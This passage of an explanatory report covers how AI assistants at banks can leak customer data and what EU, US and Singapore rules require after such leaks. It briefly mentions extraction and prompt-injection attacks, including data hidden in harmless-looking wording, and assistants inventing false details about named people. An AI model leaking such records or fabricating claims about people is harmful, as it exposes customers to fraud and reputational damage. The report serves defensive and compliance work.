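The researchers compared the synthetic examples with 115 real risky ones that three experts had checked. The average numerical representations of the two groups had a similarity of 0.97 out of 1, but averages can match even if the individual examples differ greatly. The paper does not report recall on the 115 real examples, which would have been more informative.

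It is also unclear how well the filter would suit a customer-facing assistant. The researchers' examples of risky prompts include a question about a fund's balance, and their categories include balances and transaction histories. When a customer asks for their own balance, a filter that reads only the text cannot tell the answer from a leak. Yekrangi and colleagues suggest that future versions take the user's role into account.

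### False alarms

As with membership inference, even an accurate filter can produce mostly false alarms when risky messages are rare. Suppose a bank's assistant handles 100,000 messages, of which 100 are risky, and a filter catches 98% of the risky messages and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. The filter would flag 98 risky messages and 999 harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
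| 100 risky messages | 98 | 2 |
| 99,900 harmless messages | 999 | 98,901 |

The filter misses only two risky messages, but 999 of the 1,097 it flags (about 91%) are harmless. If staff spent five minutes checking each flagged message, they would need about 91 hours.

GARD's published scores imply that it flagged roughly 15% to 18% of the harmless test examples, a false alarm rate much higher than 1%. At that rate, it would stop about 15,000 to 18,000 harmless messages in this example, and fewer than one in 100 flagged messages would be risky. Its precision in the test was much higher, at 0.86, because more than half of the test examples were risky.

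The commercial filters produced almost no false alarms in the test, but OpenAI's had a recall of 0.30, so it would miss 70 of the 100 risky messages. A bank could reduce the harm from false alarms by masking a suspicious number instead of blocking the whole answer. No filter of this kind would reliably catch data hidden in harmless-looking wording, as it was in the Social Security number experiment.

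### Monitoring and suppliers

Monitoring can catch some leaks that filters miss, though often only after someone has seen the data. FS-ISAC advises firms to record prompts, intermediate results and model versions, and to have a procedure for escalating problems. With those records and the login details, a bank could check whether each account number in an answer belonged to the logged-in customer. Ordinary software could do this, but it would miss a leak that contained no account number.

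A bank could also look for users who retrieve unusually many different documents. An early alert could limit the damage from an attack on a document store, but a single leaked balance would be much harder to spot. The bank must also protect its logs from theft.

FS-ISAC's advice is broadly consistent with the experiments on access control, but it includes no measurements of how much each step reduces leakage. For example, FS-ISAC recommends scanning prompts and responses but does not discuss how many false alarms a bank should expect.

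Smaller firms may not be able to add many of these protections. FINRA notes that they typically buy AI products whose suppliers manage the security controls. FS-ISAC advises firms to find out how suppliers store and use customer data, and says suppliers should avoid training on personal data where possible. A small broker may be unable to inspect or change a supplier's filter or model, but it can often decide which customer records to connect to the product.

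## What a leak means for customers and what the law requires

The harm from a leak depends on what it reveals, who receives it and whether the customer can replace the exposed data. A firm's legal duties depend on some of the same things, but many of those duties apply only above a threshold that a leak of one customer's record does not reach.

### Harm by type of data

| Type of data | What someone could do with it | Can the customer replace it? |
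|---|---|---|
| Fixed identifiers, such as a date of birth or Social Security number | Borrow in the customer's name or pass security checks | Rarely or never |
| Account and card numbers | Attempt payments, or make a scam look genuine | Yes, the bank can issue new ones |
| Balances and transactions | Choose victims, write convincing scams, infer health or relationships | No |
| Credentials, such as passwords and PINs | Log in to the account | Usually within minutes |

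Leaks of fixed identifiers, such as dates of birth and Social Security numbers, cause the longest-lasting harm. Lenders and call centres use these details to verify identity, so a thief can use them at firms that had no part in the leak. A bank can replace a card within days, but a date of birth cannot be changed. The US Social Security Administration can assign a new number, but only in serious cases, such as identity theft that continues after the victim has tried everything else.

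Leaked credentials are more urgent because a thief can use them immediately, but resetting them usually ends the danger. Some banks also check identity with security answers or recordings of a customer's voice. These are much harder to change, so the danger from a leak can last, as it can with a birth date.

Leaked balances and transactions make fraud more convincing. A caller who knows that a customer paid a builder £1,340 on Tuesday can easily pose as the bank's fraud team. Payments can also reveal that a customer has used a fertility clinic, joined a trade union or hired a divorce lawyer. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 (case C-184/20) that data which indirectly reveal someone's sexual orientation count as sensitive under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. The same reasoning could apply to many card payments.

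The harm from a leak can depend more on who receives the data than on the type of data. A stranger who sees a customer's address by accident will probably do nothing with it, but a violent former partner who has been looking for the address could use it to do serious harm.

### Why part of a record can be enough

A leak can identify a customer without naming them. Suppose an answer reveals a date of birth and a postcode where 40 people live. If residents' birth dates are spread evenly over 80 years, or about 29,200 days, the chance that any of the other 39 people shares the customer's date of birth is about

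39 / 29,200 ≈ 0.13%.

Anyone with a list of the residents and their birth dates could almost certainly pick out the customer.

Part of a number can also be useful to a thief. If the last four digits of a nine-digit Social Security number leak, at most 100,000 possibilities remain instead of a billion. Some firms ask callers for only those four digits, which then work as well as the whole number. The first digits matter less for many older customers because, until 2011, those digits depended on where the person applied. The hidden-number attacks by Fairoze and colleagues recovered the first digit most reliably, so their partial successes would often have helped a thief little.

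Criminals can also combine leaked details with those from older breaches. If an identity check asks for two details, as in Pai and Xian's simulated bank, a criminal who already has one needs only one more.

### False details about real people

An assistant can harm someone with false information. If it tells a caller that a named neighbour has missed three mortgage payments, the neighbour's reputation may suffer even though the model invented the missed payments. Staff might refuse someone a loan because of a default that never happened. The reader usually cannot check the answer, and in the extraction experiments most of the plausible contact details did not match real ones.

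Under the GDPR, a false statement about an identifiable person is still personal data, even if a bank's assistant invented it. The bank must keep such data accurate, and the person can demand a correction, but they might never learn what the assistant told someone else. Correcting the bank's records may not help either, because the error was never in them. It is also unclear whether the bank must report an invented detail as a breach, since none of the data it held has leaked.

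### When a model counts as personal data in the EU

Customer records in a model's context are plainly personal data. It is harder to decide whether the weights are, because they are numbers that no one can read as a customer file. The GDPR does not cover anonymous information, so if the weights are anonymous, it does not restrict how a bank copies, keeps or shares them, even if the bank trained the model on customers' letters.

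The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's national data protection authorities. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which the Irish authority requested, rejects the idea that a trained model is always anonymous. A model qualifies only if two things are both so unlikely as to be "insignificant":

- someone extracting personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model
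- someone obtaining such data from the model's answers, on purpose or by accident.

The authority must consider all means that the bank or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Relevant factors include the time and money needed, the other information an attacker could get, and the technology available. If a bank designs a model to answer questions about named customers from its training data, the model cannot be anonymous.

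Hamburg's data protection authority took a different view in July 2024, arguing that a model's weights hold only statistical relations between fragments of text. On that view, storing a model is not processing personal data, although its inputs and outputs may contain such data. The EDPB answers that information can relate to a person even in a form only a machine can read. The experiments support the EDPB where a model reproduces a rare record word for word, but Hamburg's argument is stronger for records that no known attack can recover. The EDPB's opinion guides national authorities, but courts could still disagree with it.

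### What the 2026 guidelines add

The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) update the general test. Public consultation ran until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026).

The draft treats a model as a kind of summary of its training data. The model may fail the test if someone can prompt it to obtain new information about a particular person, but only if that information comes from the person's data and could affect their rights or interests. One way to check is to remove the person's records, produce the summary again and see whether the same inference is still possible. For a model, this means training it with and without the customer's records, as researchers do when they study membership inference.

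Learning a general pattern from customer data is different from retaining information about a particular customer. In the EDPB's example, old loan data show that people with certain attributes often fail to repay. A bank can use that pattern to judge a new applicant without making the old dataset personal data. But a model that completes one borrower's account number has retained information about that borrower.

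An attack can succeed even if it works on only one person in a large dataset, but the attacker needs reasonable confidence in the result. In another of the draft's examples, a method correctly infers one employee's salary but does not count as effective, because nobody can tell which of its answers is right. A bank should be careful about relying on this example for a model that mixes real details with invented ones, because an attacker can often check a detail elsewhere, for instance by sending an email to an address the model gives.

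Neither document gives a number for "insignificant". Suppose a bank fine-tunes a model on letters from 100,000 customers, and an attacker has a one in 100,000 chance of extracting any particular customer's details. If the chances are independent, the probability of extracting at least one customer's details is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Each customer's risk looks negligible, but the attacker would probably get somebody's data. The opinion requires an insignificant likelihood "for any data subject", meaning any person in the data. A bank could read this as each customer's own risk, but an authority might not accept that reading if someone had already extracted a record.

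### What a bank that fine-tunes would have to show

A bank that claims its model is anonymous must support that claim with evidence. The EDPB expects authorities to look at how the bank selected and cleaned the training data, whether it used methods such as differential privacy, and how it tested the result. Showing that the model resists one known attack does not show that it resists others. If the bank's documents do not convince the authority, the authority can find that the bank has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if nobody has extracted a record.

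Filters on the model's answers are not enough, because the authority must also consider someone with direct access to the model. A model that only staff can use may need less testing than one open to the public. But under the draft guidelines, a firm may have to consider rogue employees and cybercriminals, and should not assume that nobody would be motivated to extract data. A contract that forbids extraction can supplement technical protection but not replace it, according to the same guidelines.

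Given the results on fine-tuned models described earlier, most banks would be safer treating the weights of these models as personal data from the start. They would then need a legal basis for the training and would have to consider whether it fits the purpose for which they collected the data. For example, a customer who complained about a fee by letter may not have expected the bank to train a chatbot on it. If a bank relies on its "legitimate interest" as the legal basis, customers also have a right to object.

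If a bank trains a model unlawfully and personal data remain in it, the data protection authority decides case by case whether the bank's later use of the model is lawful. The authority can order the bank to delete the model, among other measures. A bank that deploys a supplier's model should check that the supplier did not build it with unlawfully processed data, and check more thoroughly where the use is riskier.

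### Requests to erase data

Article 17 of the GDPR lets customers ask a firm to erase their personal data in certain circumstances. A bank can refuse where another law requires it to keep the record, as anti-money-laundering rules often do. But a duty to archive a transaction does not obviously justify keeping it in a chatbot's weights. The bank normally has one month to respond, and can take two more if the request is complex.

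If a former customer's erasure request is valid, the bank can delete their letters from the document store, the conversation logs and the fine-tuning dataset. That is enough if the model's weights are anonymous. Otherwise, the bank could also retrain the model without the letters, try to make it unlearn them, or filter them out of its answers. Retraining is the most reliable option, but it could be expensive to repeat for every request. A filter leaves the data in the weights, which is hard to describe as erasure. Article 17 contains no general exception for deletion that is technically difficult.

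The closest guidance covers a different situation, in which a developer accidentally collects sensitive data from the web. Under the EDPB's draft guidelines on web scraping from July 2026 (EDPB, 2026), developers should delete such data from their datasets on a valid request. If a model outputs the data, developers should stop this immediately, for example with stronger filters, and consider unlearning in the longer term. According to Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), the EDPB is candid that developers cannot easily make today's models unlearn something, but the draft's requirements do not always reflect this.

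An authority may be less lenient with a bank than with a company that scrapes the web. The company may not know whose data it has collected, but the bank chose its training letters and knows who wrote them. The bank could also have avoided the problem by keeping the letters in a document store, where they are easy to delete.

### Security and breach notification in the EU

The GDPR requires security that matches the risk but does not prescribe controls for language models. A bank that relied only on a system prompt to keep customers' records apart would struggle to defend that choice, since researchers have repeatedly shown that such instructions fail.

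A breach need not involve an attack. Accidental disclosure through a failure of security counts too. The current rules create three separate duties:

| Duty | When it applies | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Record the breach internally | Every personal data breach | No fixed deadline |
| Notify the data protection authority | Unless a risk to people is unlikely | Without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware |
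| Tell the people affected | When the risk to them is likely to be high | Without undue delay |

Data that a firm judged anonymous can also become identifiable later. If the firm's judgment relied on other information staying secret, and an incident exposes that information, the EDPB expects the firm to reconsider whether it has to notify anyone. Suppose a bank released a model trained on letters with the names replaced by codes. If a thief then stole the list linking codes to names, the model's outputs could identify customers even though its weights had not changed.

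EU financial firms must also follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. It requires them to report major technology incidents to their financial regulator. The first report is due within four hours of the firm classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after the firm becomes aware of it. A copied document store might count as a major incident, but one leaked balance normally would not.

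### Changes under negotiation

These duties could soon become lighter. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that member states had agreed a position on amending the GDPR and other digital laws. Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) reports that the Council wants to extend the 72-hour reporting deadline to 96 hours and revise which breaches firms must report. The European Commission's original proposal of November 2025 would have required firms to notify the authority only if a breach was likely to pose a high risk. Under that threshold, firms would not have to report many leaks of a single record to an authority.

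The Commission had also proposed narrowing the definition of personal data, but White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council decided to keep the current one. The narrower definition could have helped firms that hold customer data under codes argue that the data were not personal for them. The Council would also clarify the legal grounds for using personal data in AI training, with safeguards.

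None of this is law yet, so banks should plan for the 72-hour deadline for now. EU leaders called for agreement on all such packages before the end of 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). But the European Parliament had not settled its position by late October, and talks could not begin until it did.

### Which American rules bind which firms

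The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 is the main federal law on customer privacy at financial firms. Its privacy rules require firms to explain how they share customers' non-public information and, in many cases, to let customers opt out of sharing with unrelated companies, with exceptions for suppliers that process data for the firm. The Act's security rules, which require firms to have a programme to protect customer information, are more relevant to a leaking chatbot.

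Several regulators apply the Act, so firms that offer similar assistants may face different duties.

| Firm | Rule | Leak that triggers a report | Who hears, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | Federal banking regulators' guidance on customer data | Unauthorised access to "sensitive customer information" | The regulator as soon as possible; customers too if misuse has occurred or is reasonably possible |
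| Banks | Computer-security incident rule | An incident that seriously disrupts the bank, or is likely to | The regulator within 36 hours of the bank's determination |
| Mortgage brokers, finance companies and many payment firms | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Safeguards Rule | Someone acquires the unencrypted data of at least 500 consumers without authorisation | The FTC within 30 days of discovery |
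| Brokers and investment advisers | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Regulation S-P | Likely unauthorised access to sensitive customer data, unless serious harm or inconvenience is unlikely | Customers within 30 days |

State regulators supervise insurers. States also have their own breach laws, which typically allow 30 to 90 days to notify the people affected, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a site of the law firm Wilson Sonsini. New York's financial regulator also requires firms to have written policies on data classification and access to non-public information.

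The banking regulators define "sensitive customer information" narrowly. It generally means a name, address or phone number together with a Social Security number, driver's licence number, account number, card number, or a password or PIN that gives access to the account. Login details that give access to an account also count. A record of a year's payments to a cancer clinic would not qualify without one of these identifiers, although many customers would mind that leak far more than a leaked card number.

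The Act also makes it illegal to obtain another person's financial records by lying to "an officer, employee, or agent" of a financial institution. Congress wrote this with human staff in mind, so it is unclear whether lying only to a chatbot would count. A prosecutor might use computer-crime or fraud laws instead.

### Filings by listed companies

A listed American company must report a cybersecurity incident under Item 1.05 of the SEC's Form 8-K within four business days of deciding that the incident is material. The SEC requires the company to make that decision without unreasonable delay after discovering the incident.

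Community Bank's parent company met this deadline, filing two business days after it determined that the incident was material. The rule applied even though an employee's use of an AI tool, not an outside attack, caused the incident.

A leak can also lead to lawsuits. Several law firms announced investigations into the Community Bank incident on behalf of possible claimants. WSGR Data Advisor lists negligence, breach of implied contract and invasion of privacy among the claims customers might bring, and notes that some states allow fixed damages per person without proof of harm. Customers generally cannot sue under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, so state law is very important to them.

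### FINRA's guidance on prompt injection

FINRA's page on prompt injection is educational material and creates no new duties for brokers. FINRA had already told firms in 2024 that its existing rules, including those on supervision, apply to generative AI as they do to other technology, so a broker cannot excuse a leak on the grounds that no rule mentions chatbots.

The danger varies with the size of the firm. Small firms, which mostly rely on their suppliers' security controls, face more danger if a supplier's system can reach their other systems. FINRA warns that an attack on a midsize firm could expose customer data, interfere with compliance monitoring or reveal trading strategies. Large firms connect models to customer databases and trading systems, so one weakness could expose far more data.

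This fits the evidence on access from earlier experiments, but FINRA gives no measurements and does not say how often firms should test.

### Proposed rules in Singapore

Singapore addresses AI more directly. In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk management for all the financial institutions it regulates, covering generative AI and agents. Firms would be expected to keep an inventory of their AI systems, rate how much harm each could do, and apply controls over data, testing, human oversight and outside suppliers in proportion to that rating.

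An inventory would help firms in both the EU and the United States report leaks, because a firm cannot report which customers a leak affected if it does not know which records its assistants can access. In Singapore, guidelines of this kind do not have the force of law, although the regulator can take them into account when it assesses a firm. Breach notices fall under the country's general data protection law, which requires a firm to notify the data protection authority within three days of deciding that a breach is likely to cause significant harm or affects at least 500 people.

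### One leaked address and balance

Suppose a customer named Anna asks her bank's AI assistant about a loan. The assistant answers with the name, address and savings balance of another customer, Ben, because staff filed his letter under her customer number. Anna calls the bank at 9 a.m. on Monday, and by 3 p.m. the bank has confirmed the mistake.

In the EU, this is very probably a personal data breach. The EDPB's guidelines on breach notification (9/2022) describe a similar case in which someone calls a bank because they have received another person's monthly statement. The bank investigates within 24 hours, notifies the authority, and tells the customer whose statement it was if the risk to them is high. Following that example, Anna's bank would have until 3 p.m. on Thursday to notify the authority, or until 3 p.m. on Friday under the Council's proposed 96-hour limit. The bank must investigate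 promptly, because it cannot delay the deadline by choosing not to find out what happened.

Whether the bank must tell Ben depends on the risk to him. If Anna is a stranger who deletes the message, the risk is probably low. If she is a former partner he has been hiding from, the risk is high and he needs to know at once. The bank may not know how they are connected, which is a good reason to tell him anyway.

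The outcome in the United States would be very different, even though the harm to Ben is the same.

| Possible duty | Would this leak trigger it? |
|---|---|
| Banking regulators' guidance on customer data | Probably not, because the answer contained no account number or other listed identifier |
| 36-hour incident rule | No, the bank's operations continued normally |
| FTC rule, if the firm were a finance company | No, it affected one person and not 500 |
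| Regulation S-P, if the firm were a broker | Possibly, if the leak could cause Ben serious harm |
| State breach laws | Usually not, because most require a name together with a listed identifier |
| Form 8-K | Almost certainly not |

An American bank might therefore have no duty to tell anyone, though a careful bank would still tell Ben. If the answer had also contained his account number, the bank would have to notify its regulator, and also Ben if misuse were reasonably possible.

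The bank also needs to find out whether this was the only leak. If a finance company's assistant handled 30 million conversations a year and revealed another customer's record in one of every 50,000, it would leak 600 times a year. The FTC rule applies to an event that involves at least 500 consumers, but it is unclear whether 600 separate answers caused by the same fault count as one event or 600. The company could not count the leaks unless it had logged which records entered each conversation.

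### Who answers for an outside model provider

Suppose Anna's bank runs its assistant on another company's model. In the EU, the bank remains the "controller", the party that decides why and how to use the data. A provider that only follows the bank's instructions is a "processor". It must protect the data and tell the bank about a breach without undue delay, and the bank then notifies the authority. Under DORA, a financial firm stays fully responsible for meeting its obligations when it uses outside technology services.

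A provider has these duties even if it does not know who the customers are. The Court of Justice ruled in 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*, that the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. But the EDPB says a processor must judge this from the controller's perspective. So if the bank can identify Ben from a customer number, his record is personal data for the provider too.

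The cause of the leak affects who ultimately pays. If bank staff misfiled the letter, the provider did nothing wrong. If a fault in the provider's software mixed up two conversations, and the bank and the provider were each responsible for some of the harm, Ben could claim compensation from either company, and the one that paid could recover a share from the other. He might not need to prove that anyone misused his data, because the Court of Justice held in 2023 (case C-340/21) that a well-founded fear of misuse can itself count as damage.

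A provider that uses the bank's conversations to train models for its own purposes would normally become a controller for that use. It would then need its own legal basis and have its own duties to customers, and the bank would have to justify handing over the data. Contracts should therefore settle whether the provider may train on customer data. WSGR Data Advisor also advises firms not to rely on a supplier's certifications alone.

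American regulators likewise expect a firm to oversee its suppliers and do not let it transfer its responsibilities to them by contract. Regulation S-P requires a broker to make sure that its suppliers report any breach of customer information systems to it within 72 hours. That is difficult for a small broker with little bargaining power, but it still owes its customers the same duty.

The law is least settled for leaks like those Fairoze and colleagues demonstrated, where an answer hints at a fact without stating it. If an ordinary-looking email lets an expert guess that Ben has missed a payment, the expert has learned something about him from data the bank holds. The EDPB's opinion covers probabilistic extraction from a model's weights, but neither it nor the American reporting rules explain when a statistical hint from the context becomes a disclosure. A bank would first have to notice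 the hint, and its usual filters would not have flagged the email.
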